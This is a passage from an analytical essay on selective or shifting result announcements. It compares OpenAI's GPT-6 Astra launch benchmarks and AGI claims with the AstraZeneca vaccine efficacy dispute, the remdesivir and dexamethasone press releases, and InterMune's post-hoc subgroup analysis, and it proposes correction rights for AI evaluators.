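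### "Not claiming that it is AGI"

Near the end of its post, ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote separately that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less restrained, ending a closed press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He told reporters that "it might be about this model". The slogan, which Axios used in its headline, sounds much more certain than his explanation.

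The two organisations also mean different things by AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's long-standing definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Scores on a set of grid games are some evidence of AGI in ARC Prize's sense but very little evidence of it in OpenAI's, because a model could learn the games quickly and still be unable to run a payroll department.

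Journalists connected them anyway. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score", although Axios' account of the briefing doesn't mention ARC-AGI-3. In an earlier article, The Next Web called Brockman an interested party but said the benchmark gave his claim more support than such claims usually get. Such coverage is predictable when a launch includes both a human-parity quotation and an AGI slogan.

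When OpenAI launched o3 in 2024, it hadn't claimed to have reached AGI, so ARC Prize's denial added little. In 2026 the denial addressed something Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told reporters, and it should have been in the quotation on OpenAI's page. Kamradt may not have known what Brockman planned to say, but he knew he was supplying a sentence about human parity to a company whose stated goal is AGI, and that was reason enough to include the denial.

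### One sentence from Epoch AI

Further down the page, under a heading about scientific discovery, OpenAI quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." OpenAI gave no date, source or link for the quote and didn't explain which story Burnham meant. Burnham may have written the sentence for the launch, or OpenAI may have taken it from a longer comment that qualified it.

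The most likely subject is mathematics. The next paragraph introduces new results about gaps between prime numbers, and Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark that Epoch made and OpenAI paid for. A benchmark maker whose hardest problems no longer challenge the best model could reasonably call that the end of an era. But this would be a claim about benchmarks, and OpenAI used it to introduce a claim about scientific discovery. Brockman announced an "AGI era" the same day, and some readers probably took the statement as an endorsement of that too.

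Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but its 164 on the software engineering version was behind Fable 5.1's 167. These scores support a claim of a new era in mathematics much better than a claim of a new era in general. Burnham's sentence doesn't name a model, subject or measure, so it could have accompanied almost any result on the page.

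### Numbers that changed during the launch

OpenAI gave journalists draft launch materials under embargo. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that the draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. The published page had 99.9%.

In ARC Prize's table, the 98.6% matches the adapter run at maximum effort, and the 99.9% matches the run at high effort. OpenAI reports its best score across effort settings, so someone probably replaced the first result with the highest one. OpenAI didn't describe the change that way. It told Fortune that it always verifies results before publication, that changes between draft and final version are normal, and that harness and reasoning level affect scores.

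A change of 1.3 points makes no practical difference here, and a single run per setting can't show that high effort is better than maximum effort. The change still caused confusion because several versions of the figures soon circulated. ClawBeat's *OpenAI will sell you Astra, but not the system that scored 98.6%* (2026) preserves a New Stack headline, published the day after launch, with the draft's figure. Fortune gave the live figure as 99.99%, which TNW repeated, although OpenAI's page has 99.9%. Chollet posted 66% for the Standard harness instead of 62.7%. ARC Prize's table was the best source for resolving these discrepancies because it listed the harness and reasoning setting for every score.

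OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and republished it with different figures. The company first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally told Fortune it couldn't disclose the reason, which it said was unrelated to the benchmarks. Franzen's article had gone up at 2 p.m., as planned. For much of the next two hours, people could read news stories about Astra but couldn't reliably open the page with the footnotes.

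Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed, some of them more than once. A copy from 5 September shows what happened next:

| Score | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Evening of 4 September | 5 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
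| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

All five scores returned to their original values. Anyone writing from the page on the first evening could have reported that Astra led Fable 5.1 by almost 20 points in mathematics, but the lead on the final page was about 10. The Japanese version also lists a FrontierMath score of 90.2% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 87.8% in the English version.

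OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Noise is a good explanation for two runs giving different results, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced a published result with another and then changed it back. If repeated runs vary that much, the company should publish a range instead of a figure with a decimal place.

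Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of test items behind the hallucination rate. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data and evaluation company, was less suspicious. He told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, settings and grading are still changing. He wanted companies to say what they had changed when they revised a score.

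The evidence fits a disorganised launch at least as well as deliberate manipulation. Different teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team, which makes mistakes easy. Some changes also helped competitors, including one that raised two Claude models' scores on a health benchmark. But the most noticeable temporary changes made Astra look better, and OpenAI didn't list the revisions on the page. It did add a footnote attributing Sol's low exploit score to a limit on the number of turns in the test. It had told Fortune that the higher score came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy. Both explanations could be true, but a reader would need the news article and the footnote to learn why the score changed twice.

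## AstraZeneca's vaccine result, March 2021: the monitoring board objects

Outsiders found OpenAI's changes to Astra's scores only by comparing archived copies, whereas AstraZeneca's vaccine figure drew a public objection within a day. On a Monday in March 2021, the company announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a large American trial. The trial's monitoring board had seen newer, less favorable data and objected that night. A US government institute made the objection public within hours, and by Thursday the company had published a new figure of 76%.

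### Who held which data

Researchers at 88 sites in the United States, Chile and Peru enrolled about 32,000 adults. They randomly assigned two people to the vaccine for every one assigned to a placebo, and gave each person two doses four weeks apart. A participant counted as a case if symptoms began at least 15 days after the second dose and a laboratory test confirmed the infection. An efficacy of 79% means vaccinated people fell ill at about a fifth of the placebo group's rate.

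AstraZeneca designed the trial with US health agencies and the lead investigators, helped collect the data, and analyzed them with a contractor. But while the trial was running, the company didn't know who had received the vaccine, so it could count cases but couldn't calculate efficacy.

*Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, by Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, describes from the inside how the monitoring board worked. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which helped fund the trial, had appointed the board's 11 experts to monitor all the government-funded Covid vaccine trials. Statisticians showed them the results for each group in closed session. Members received at most $200 a meeting and had no financial ties to companies developing Covid vaccines.

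The board had a lot of information but very little authority. It advised an oversight group made up of one representative each from AstraZeneca, NIAID and BARDA, the federal agency that paid for much of the trial. Board members had agreed in writing to keep all discussions and materials confidential. The chair needed the company's permission even to discuss a safety problem with the drug regulator.

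NIAID was in an awkward position between AstraZeneca and the monitoring board. It helped fund the trial and had a seat in the oversight group. One of its statisticians was also the board's executive secretary and attended the closed sessions.

### Four days in March

The disagreement began before the announcement, according to *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a Washington Post report carried by The Nation Thailand. The board first saw the 79% figure in an analysis of cases up to 17 February and called it "unstable" because experts had not yet decided whether many suspected cases should count. At a later meeting, with data up to 16 March, efficacy was 75%. The board advised giving the results to the company but strongly recommended that it first settle 33 remaining cases, which could lower the figure to 69%.

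AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Trial Met Primary Efficacy Endpoint in Preventing COVID-19*, published on Monday 22 March, reported 79% efficacy from an interim analysis of 141 cases, without a confidence interval or the date of the last case included. It also reported, accurately, that the monitoring board had found no safety concerns, but a reader could easily assume that the board was also satisfied with the efficacy figure a few lines above.

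This was effectively a joint announcement. The US National Institutes of Health, NIAID's parent body, issued its own release giving 78.9%, which NATAP reproduces. The vaccine's inventors announced the result in the University of Oxford's *USA, Chile and Peru interim trial data show Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine is safe*, whose full headline adds "and highly-effective".

Late that evening the board wrote to AstraZeneca, NIAID and BARDA. It complained that the company had released the data "most favorable for the study" rather than the most recent and complete data, and that such decisions "erode public trust in the scientific process".

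Soon after midnight, NIAID said in a public statement that the board was concerned that AstraZeneca "may have included outdated information", which may have given "an incomplete view of the efficacy data". AstraZeneca replied later on Tuesday in its *Update following statement by NIAID on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*. It disclosed the cut-off of 17 February, pointed out that the trial plan had specified the interim analysis in advance, and promised newer results within 48 hours.

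AstraZeneca published the updated results on Thursday 25 March in *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021). Efficacy was now 76%, based on 190 cases, with 14 suspected cases still to be settled. The company gave a confidence interval this time but again left out the cut-off date, which had been the subject of the dispute. *Phase 3 Safety and Efficacy of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) Covid-19 Vaccine* (Falsey, Sobieszczyk and Hirsch, 2021) provided the date in September, along with a final efficacy figure.

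| Source | Cases up to | Confirmed cases | Efficacy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company, 22 March | 17 February | 141 | 79% | Not given (roughly 70% to 85%) |
| Board's letter, 22 March | 16 March | Not reported; 33 unsettled | 75%, possibly 69% | Not reported |
| Company, 25 March | 5 March | 190; 14 unsettled | 76% | 68% to 82% |
| Final paper, September | 5 March | 203 | 74.0% | 65.3% to 80.5% |

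### How close are 79% and 76%?

AstraZeneca didn't say how the 141 cases divided between the groups, but 79% implies about 42 in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group, assuming equal follow-up. Halving the 42 allows for the vaccine group's double size:

efficacy = 1 − (42/2)/99 ≈ 79%

Monday's 79% efficacy estimate has a rough 95% interval of 70% to 85%, calculated by multiplying and dividing the ratio of the two rates, 0.21, by e^(1.96 × √(1/42 + 1/99)), or about 1.43. Thursday's 76% is well inside that range, and Monday's 79% is inside Thursday's published interval. In Science News' *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine holds up in an updated analysis of trial data*, Stephen Evans of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine called the small drop "not unexpected", since efficacy fluctuates as cases accumulate.

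Overlapping intervals are a crude test here, though, because 141 of the 190 cases are in both figures. The 49 new cases are more informative. By the same arithmetic, about 20 were in the vaccine group and 29 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of about 66%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the old and new cases about one time in six. So the new cases are weak evidence that the vaccine's efficacy was below 79%, but the result among them was worse than the three-point change in the total suggests.

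The unsettled cases mattered too. Between March and September the company confirmed 13 more, and the estimate fell by another two points.

### Choosing the cut

The board objected that AstraZeneca knew of newer data but led with the older, better number. An objection to the three-percentage-point difference alone would have been weak.

AstraZeneca had a reasonable defense. Specifying analyses in advance is meant to stop companies from choosing to count cases when the results look best. The trial plan required at least 75 confirmed cases for the interim analysis and at least 150 for the primary one. AstraZeneca had enough cases for the interim analysis but hadn't finished validating the primary one, and publishing unvalidated figures can also get a company into trouble.

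A plan with two analyses prevents cherry-picking only if the company reports each one when it is ready. By late March AstraZeneca had an interim result more than a month old and a preliminary look at the next one. On the Sunday before the announcement, it had shown US officials a preliminary analysis suggesting that the result would hold up. It could have announced the 79% with its date and added that newer data, still under review, pointed to the mid-70s. It could also have waited three days for the primary analysis without readers losing anything.

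As with METR's time horizons, a confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of choice. If a company can look at two data cuts and announce the higher result, its figures will be too high on average, even if every interval is calculated correctly.

It is less clear whether AstraZeneca also ignored explicit advice. National Geographic reported that the board had told the company to put the lower numbers in the press release, and Medical Xpress (2021) summarized the Post's story similarly. The Post's own article mentions only the recommendation to settle the 33 cases. According to KFF Health News, NIAID director Anthony Fauci told Politico that the board reacted when it saw the press release and noticed that newer data were missing. His account suggests that nobody had shown the board a draft.

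The efficacy estimate continued to change with the data cutoff, so none of these percentages means much without its cutoff date. *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222*, a later paper on the same trial, used cases up to 30 July 2021 and found an efficacy of 67.0%.

### How a confidential letter became front-page news

The board could not itself correct the press release. The investigators and the sponsor are responsible for reporting a trial, as *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains, and confidentiality barred the board's members from going to the press. They could write to the oversight group's member organisations, one of which, NIAID, was free to speak publicly.

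In STAT's *AstraZeneca may have used ’outdated information’ on vaccine*, Fauci described the letter as harsh and explained why NIAID couldn't leave it unanswered. NIAID's parent body had also announced the 78.9% figure the day before, so silence would have left the government's name on a figure its own experts considered misleading.

The statement contained no numbers, so readers couldn't tell whether efficacy might be 75% or 35%. It also omitted that the board had raised no safety problem. Details came out through the press instead. An anonymous senior official described the letter to the Associated Press, as The Day's *AstraZeneca accused of cherry-picking vaccine study data* shows, and the Post obtained a copy. One federal official compared the company to a student who tells their mother about an A in the first quiz after getting a C in the course, which wildly exaggerates the difference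 between 79% and 75%.

Even a specialist outlet misread NIAID's statement. *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, said the concern was about "promising safety data". This was an especially bad misunderstanding because several European countries had paused the vaccine a week earlier over reports of blood clots. One more sentence in the statement would have made it much less likely.

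### Credibility or confidence?

Some experts thought the intervention did more harm than good. Adrian Hill, one of the Oxford scientists behind the vaccine, called the board's behavior "extraordinary" and asked what it was doing for public confidence. Evans said boards and investigators sometimes disagree, but usually in private. The British charity HIV i-Base argued in *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine* that the board had undermined a good vaccine and then been "so far out with their own prediction".

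The final result weakens that last criticism. The Post gave the board's range as 69% to 75%, while the New York Times gave 69% to 74%, according to OrthoAtlanta's *AstraZeneca Reports Slightly Lower Estimate of Its COVID Vaccine's Effectiveness*. The final figure of 74.0% is within both ranges, while the company's 76% is above them. The bottom of the range does look pessimistic, though. Assuming the board's 75% was based on about 190 confirmed cases, the 33 unsettled cases would have lowered it to 69% only if about two-thirds of them were in the vaccine group, the share expected if the vaccine had prevented none of them.

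Others blamed the company. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, found it hard to see why the company would report stronger numbers when newer, weaker ones were available, and welcomed the government's quick response. In Public Citizen's *Statement*, Michael Carome blamed the practice of announcing important results by company press release. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at Georgetown University, worried that the dispute would put people off all Covid vaccines, but held AstraZeneca entirely responsible.

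In The Week's *Fauci says AstraZeneca made 'unforced error,' but vaccine still looks 'very good'*, Fauci called the announcement an "unforced error" and feared that the episode would add to vaccine hesitancy. He later played it down to BuzzFeed News as a "little bump in the road".

There is little evidence of how the dispute affected public confidence. The New York Times doubted that the new data would repair the company's credibility, and Axios expected lasting damage to its image, but these were journalists' judgments, not survey results. Even with a before-and-after poll, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the dispute from that of the previous week's blood-clot reports. The poll also wouldn't show what would have happened if the board had kept quiet and the letter had leaked a month later. Such a leak seems quite likely, given how quickly the letter did leak.

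On balance, NIAID's public correction was justified but badly worded. It led AstraZeneca to publish newer data in under three days, with a confidence interval and a count of cases still under review. Most of the unnecessary harm came from the hours when people knew something was wrong but didn't know how serious the problem was.

### What an evaluator would need

An AI evaluator named in a lab's launch post is usually less able than the monitoring board to make an objection public. It may have signed similar confidentiality terms, and it rarely has a government institute that receives its objections and can publish them. If the lab quotes an old score, or the better of two, the evaluator may need the lab's permission to say so.

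The evaluator therefore needs a contractual right to correct any statement that uses its name or results, without the lab's approval, even if the correction reveals a figure that would otherwise stay confidential. The right should cover selective statements as well as false ones, since AstraZeneca's 79% was a genuine result. The contract should also name someone at the lab who can change the announcement page on launch day, and let the evaluator publish the correction on its own site if that person doesn't act.

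Three days was quick for a vaccine trial, but reporters finish most of their stories about an AI launch on the first afternoon, so a two-hour deadline would be more useful. The evaluator can draft most of the correction beforehand and should include the numbers that NIAID left out. The board's version could have read: "The 79% covers cases up to 17 February. With cases up to 16 March, efficacy is about 75%, and unsettled cases could lower it to 69%. We have found no safety concerns, and the vaccine works."

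## Remdesivir and dexamethasone, 2020: results announced before the paper

On 29 April 2020, eleven months before NIAID publicly corrected AstraZeneca, the institute's director, Anthony Fauci, told reporters at the White House that the antiviral drug remdesivir helped hospitalized Covid-19 patients recover faster. NIAID had run the trial, and the drug company Gilead Sciences had supplied the remdesivir. The paper came out 23 days later. In June, researchers at Oxford announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. They also hadn't published a paper yet, but their announcement included much more of the evidence.

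### Three statements in one day

Gilead (2020) was the first to announce, writing in a short statement that it was "aware of positive data" from the trial and understood that the trial had met its primary endpoint. It gave no figures and left the details to NIAID. Bloomberg's *Gilead says COVID-19 recovery drug hit primary target* (2020) is timestamped 9:05 a.m., more than two and a half hours before the White House event began.

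Gilead was in much the same position as an AI lab when an outsider tests its model. Its employees joined weekly calls about the trial, but NIAID made the decisions. Gilead's shares rose 6% that day, but its statement was still the most cautious of the three, because the company added that remdesivir had "not yet been demonstrated to be safe or effective".

According to the White House transcript, a reporter asked President Trump about Gilead's drug remdesivir during a meeting with Louisiana's governor. Fauci offered to give details later, but Trump told him to go ahead. Fauci said researchers had randomly assigned more than 1,000 patients to remdesivir or a placebo. The median time to recovery was 11 days with remdesivir and 15 with the placebo, and 8% of the remdesivir group had died, compared with 11% of the placebo group.

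After Fauci had spoken, NIH (2020) issued a written release that put the deaths at 8.0% and 11.6% and reported a "31% faster time to recovery". Recovery time fell from 15 days to 11, which is a drop of only 27%. The 31% is almost certainly a difference in recovery rates, meaning that on any given day a patient still ill was about 31% more likely to recover with remdesivir than with the placebo. The gap between 27% and 31% is small, but few readers would have guessed that NIH was mixing two measures.

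The same day, The Lancet published a Chinese trial of remdesivir in 237 patients that found no significant benefit. *Lancet Lifts Embargo to Sound Cautionary Note about Remdesivir* (Niforatos and Faust, 2020) reported that the journal lifted its embargo early because of the other announcements, so that people could discuss the drug with at least one full paper available. Fauci called the Chinese trial underpowered and "not an adequate study". Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute told Reuters that the trial was the only result he would rely on, "and that was negative".

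Fauci was right that the trial was too small, and its result didn't contradict his. Patients on remdesivir improved at 1.23 times the rate of the others, with a 95% interval of 0.87 to 1.75. That interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and the American trial's 1.32, so "inconclusive" would have been a better word than "negative".

### "This will be the standard of care"

The standard of care is the treatment that doctors are expected to give and that researchers compare new treatments with. Fauci first said that other trials now had "a new standard of care", a fairly narrow point about research. NIAID acted on it by leaving a placebo-only group out of its next trial. He then said, "This will be the standard of care," without specifying which patients he meant.

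When Trump asked whether the drug suited earlier or later stages of the illness, Fauci said the trial had proved a benefit only in hospitalized patients. But those patients ranged from people who needed no oxygen to people on ventilators. Janet Wittes, a statistician quoted in STAT's *Remdesivir*, worried that remdesivir would become "the treatment for everybody" before anyone knew who should get it.

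The phrase also turned a measurement into a recommendation. Doctors recommending a treatment have to weigh its benefits against its side effects, its cost and the alternatives, and the trial had measured only some of these.

Fauci was more careful about deaths. He said that mortality "trended towards being better" but had "not yet reached statistical significance". The p-value was 0.059, which means that if the drug had no effect on deaths, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The usual cutoff of 5% is only a convention, so the result was still some evidence that remdesivir saved lives, though not strong evidence. But "trended" and "not yet" imply that more data would make the result significant, when more data could have moved it in either direction.

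The written release was less clear about statistical significance than Fauci's spoken remarks. NIH wrote that the results "suggested a survival benefit" and put the p-value in parentheses, without explaining that the difference was not significant. At the o3 launch, by contrast, ARC Prize included its caveats in its report but not on stage. Fauci also rounded 11.6% down to 11%, which made the drug look slightly less effective, so he does not seem to have been trying to inflate the result.

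Two other facts were missing from both versions. About 300 of the 1,063 patients had neither recovered nor finished their 29 days of follow-up. NIAID had changed the trial's primary outcome partway through, from patients' condition on day 15, measured on an eight-point scale, to time to recovery. Statisticians who couldn't see any results proposed the change on 22 March, after reports from elsewhere that the illness could last longer than expected. The public registry didn't show the change until 16 April, less than two weeks before the announcement.

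The change of outcome looks legitimate, and remdesivir also did better on the original measure. But such a change is one of the first things a skeptical reader looks for, and NIAID had a good explanation and could have given it on the first day.

### Why NIAID did not wait

Fauci's main reason was ethical. Once a trial shows clearly that a drug works, he said, researchers must immediately tell the patients on placebo so that they can have it. He also told Reuters that he was concerned about leaks (Steenhuysen, 2020, *Fauci says leak concerns fueled his White House revelation of Gilead drug*). Scientists around the world had learned the result in a conference call on Tuesday evening, and "people were starting to leak it". The White House had no daily virus briefing planned for Wednesday, so Fauci accepted an invitation to speak at the governor's visit.

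NIAID's duty to the patients on placebo was a strong reason to tell their doctors the results at once, but it could do that privately. According to STAT, NIAID started offering the placebo patients remdesivir after 28 April. The duty was a weaker reason to announce the results publicly, although patients outside the trial also stood to benefit, and American regulators soon authorized the drug for emergency use.

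The risk of leaks is the better argument for going public. Partial results from other remdesivir trials had already reached the press, and dozens of investigators now knew the result of this one. That explains why NIAID moved quickly, but it could still have published its written release first and had Fauci speak from it. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told Reuters that he found the result encouraging but didn't want to learn about it "via a photo opportunity from the Oval Office".

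Nissen's more serious objection was that giving remdesivir to the placebo group made it harder to find out whether the drug prevented deaths, which he called "a lost opportunity". H. Clifford Lane, NIAID's clinical director, asked in reply how many patients anyone would want to put at risk of dying to get a slightly lower p-value. That is a good answer on behalf of the patients in the trial, but it understates the value of the extra data for treating everyone who fell ill later.

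NIAID also decided on its own to switch those patients and to publish. The monitoring board had recommended sharing the results with NIAID's team and dropping the placebo-only group from the next trial, but not that patients in this trial switch drugs.

AI evaluators can rarely claim this kind of urgency for a record score, because nobody's treatment depends on hearing about it that day. They would have a much better case if they found that the safeguards on a model already in public use didn't work.

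### What the later evidence showed

The New England Journal of Medicine published the preliminary report, Beigel (2020), on 22 May. The medians were still 11 and 15 days, but readers could now see the results by how much help patients needed with breathing when they joined. In this table, a ratio above 1 means faster recovery with remdesivir:

| Breathing support at the start | Patients | Recovery rate ratio (95% interval) | Deaths by day 14, remdesivir and placebo |
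| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 127 | 1.38 (0.94 to 2.03) | 1 and 1 |
| Oxygen | 421 | 1.47 (1.17 to 1.84) | 4 and 19 |
| High-flow oxygen or a mask ventilator | 197 | 1.20 (0.79 to 1.81) | 13 and 13 |
| Ventilator or artificial lung | 272 | 0.95 (0.64 to 1.42) | 13 and 19 |

The benefit was clear only for patients on ordinary oxygen. Patients on ventilators were a quarter of the trial, and there was no sign that they recovered faster. Beigel cautioned that the differences between the groups could be due to chance and that follow-up may have been too short for the sickest patients, so the table doesn't prove that remdesivir is useless for people on ventilators. NIH's *Peer-reviewed data shows remdesivir for COVID-19 improves time to recovery* (2020) narrowed the recommendation to hospitalized patients who needed oxygen and stated explicitly that the difference in deaths was not significant.

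The final report took another 139 days, according to Brief19 (2020). By then the median recovery time was 10 days with remdesivir and 15 with the placebo. Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues (2020) reported in *Remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19* that mortality by day 29 was 11.4% with remdesivir and 15.2% with the placebo. The hazard ratio for death was 0.73, with a confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.03, so the difference that had "not yet" reached significance in April was still not significant in the trial's final results.

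The World Health Organization's much larger Solidarity trial found no clear effect on deaths in its interim results, released in October 2020. *Remdesivir and three other drugs for hospitalised patients with COVID-19* (2022) gave the final results. The remdesivir comparison covered 8,275 patients, and 14.5% of those given the drug died, compared with 15.6% of those not given it. Patients already on ventilators did no better with remdesivir. Among the rest, 11.9% died with it and 13.5% without it, or about one fewer death for every 60 people treated.

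Nissen was therefore too pessimistic in fearing that nobody could study deaths properly, although Solidarity's investigators wished they could have enrolled another 10,000 patients.

They also found a problem with the American trial's best-known numbers. By chance, 49% of its placebo patients had started in the higher-risk groups, compared with 42% of those on remdesivir. Among lower-risk patients, the drug shortened median recovery time by only one or two days, well below the four days Fauci had announced.

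A median can exaggerate a small imbalance like this. Suppose 51% of patients recover within ten days and the rest take at least three weeks. The median is then ten days or less. If only 49% recover within ten days, it jumps to three weeks or more. The rate ratio is steadier, and went only from 1.32 to 1.31 when Beigel adjusted for how ill patients had been at the start. Fauci was right that the basic conclusion wouldn't change, but the widely quoted number of days was less robust. METR's time horizon is also a 50% point, so it has a similar weakness.

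### The dexamethasone release

RECOVERY was a trial of several possible Covid-19 treatments in more than 175 British hospitals. Its investigators announced their first major success on 16 June in the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020). They had randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone.

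Dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days by about a third among ventilated patients (rate ratio 0.65, confidence interval 0.48 to 0.88) and by a fifth among those on oxygen only (0.80, 0.67 to 0.96). In the next sentence, the investigators wrote that there was "no benefit" for patients who didn't need help breathing. They also gave an estimate doctors could use, that treating about 8 ventilated patients, or about 25 on oxygen only, would prevent one death.

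Peter Horby, one of the chief investigators, also used the phrase "standard of care". But he had just specified people sick enough to need oxygen, and he said dexamethasone should become the standard "in these patients".

The release had three faults. Its headline gave the largest effect in any group, preceded by "up to". It omitted the effect on deaths across all patients, although 28-day mortality was the trial's primary outcome. And "no benefit" understated the possible harm to the third group, whose rate ratio was 1.22 with an interval of 0.86 to 1.75. A doctor considering dexamethasone for a mild case needed to know that it might be harmful.

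Still, the finding reached at least some readers. *Covid-19*, Mahase's news story in the BMJ, reported the lack of benefit in its second sentence.

The preprint followed on 22 June. It reported that 29.0% of ventilated patients died with dexamethasone and 40.7% without, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*. That is one death prevented for every 8.5 patients treated, which was consistent with the release. The journal version, by Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020), appeared on 17 July.

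| | Remdesivir, 29 April | Dexamethasone, 16 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who spoke | Gilead, then NIAID's director at the White House | The chief investigators, through their university |
| Data with the claim | Recovery times and death rates for all patients together | Size of each group; effects with intervals at three levels of breathing support |
| Null findings | Fauci said that the difference in deaths wasn't significant; the written release gave only a p-value | "No benefit" without breathing support, in the main text but not the headline |
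| Wait for the evidence | 23 days for a journal report | 6 days for a preprint, 31 for a journal report |

Remdesivir's peer-reviewed report actually came out faster. The preprint made the difference, because doctors could check the dexamethasone claim within a week.

RECOVERY's investigators also had an easier job, because they had a large effect on deaths to report, six times as many patients, and an old drug that no company was waiting to sell. But NIAID already had most of the data it needed for a more careful statement, such as "Patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 11 days instead of 15. We don't know yet whether it saves lives or which patients it helps most, and we are still following about 300 of them."

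### The Ingelfinger rule

Medical researchers once had a strong practical reason not to announce results before their paper was published. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that the journal wouldn't publish work whose main findings had already appeared elsewhere, including in the news. Other journals adopted similar rules. Ingelfinger wanted to keep the journal's material new. His successor, Arnold Relman, defended the rule mainly as a way to have findings peer reviewed before they reached the public. Critics said it delayed useful information and protected the journals' own publicity.

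The rule had an exception for talks at scientific meetings and another for urgent public health findings. The medical journal editors' shared guidelines allow researchers to release findings with immediate implications for public health without losing the chance to publish them later. Early in 2020, leading journals also promised not to penalize authors for sharing coronavirus findings before submission. Both announcements fitted the public health exception, and the New England Journal published both trials.

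The exception lets researchers announce results early without penalty, but it doesn't require them to state the sample size, the uncertainty or the groups that didn't benefit. NIAID and Oxford decided for themselves what to include. AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites, where no editor can penalize them for announcing too soon or too vaguely, so any minimum standard has to come from their own policies or their contracts with labs.

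## InterMune, 2002: a press release that led to a fraud conviction

Fraud law sets a loose outer limit on how a company can announce a result. On 28 August 2002, the American drug company InterMune announced that its drug Actimmune had reduced deaths from a fatal lung disease by 70% in some patients. The numbers were accurate, but InterMune had defined that group only after seeing the trial's results. A jury later convicted the company's chief executive, W. Scott Harkonen, over the press release.

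### One failed trial, three more analyses

Actimmune is a brand of interferon gamma-1b, a protein that stimulates the immune system. American regulators had approved it for two rare diseases that mainly affect children, but InterMune saw a much larger market in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. At the time, half of patients with the disease died within about three years of diagnosis. The evidence that Actimmune might help them came from an Austrian study of 18 people.

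InterMune then ran a much better test, in which researchers randomly assigned 330 patients to the drug or a placebo. The primary endpoint was survival without any worsening of the lungs. Before seeing the results, the company also listed eight exploratory endpoints and ten secondary ones, the latter ranked by clinical relevance, with survival seventh.

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013), opposing Harkonen's petition to the Supreme Court, gives the prosecution's account of what happened next. The drug missed its primary endpoint by a wide margin, with a p-value of 0.52, and missed all ten secondary endpoints. Deaths were about 40% lower with Actimmune, but the p-value was 0.084, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Michael Crager, InterMune's chief biostatistician, thought this might justify a new trial with survival as its main outcome, but he told Harkonen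 there was no evidence of how the drug could be keeping people alive, since it hadn't improved their lungs.

Crager then looked only at patients whose lungs worked relatively well. After seeing that result, Harkonen asked him to split the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, using boundaries that InterMune chose. Finally, Harkonen asked him to combine the mild and moderate cases.

| Analysis | Deaths, Actimmune | Deaths, placebo | p-value |
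| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients (planned) | About 16 of 162 | About 28 of 168 | 0.084 |
| Better lung function (first later analysis) | 3 of 90 | 12 of 92 | 0.024 |
| Mild and moderate cases combined (third later analysis) | 6 of 126 | 21 of 128 | 0.004 |

The death counts in the first row are estimates from percentages in *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases*, a medical review. (The Justice Department's brief wrongly describes the 92 placebo patients in the second row as people with worse lungs.)

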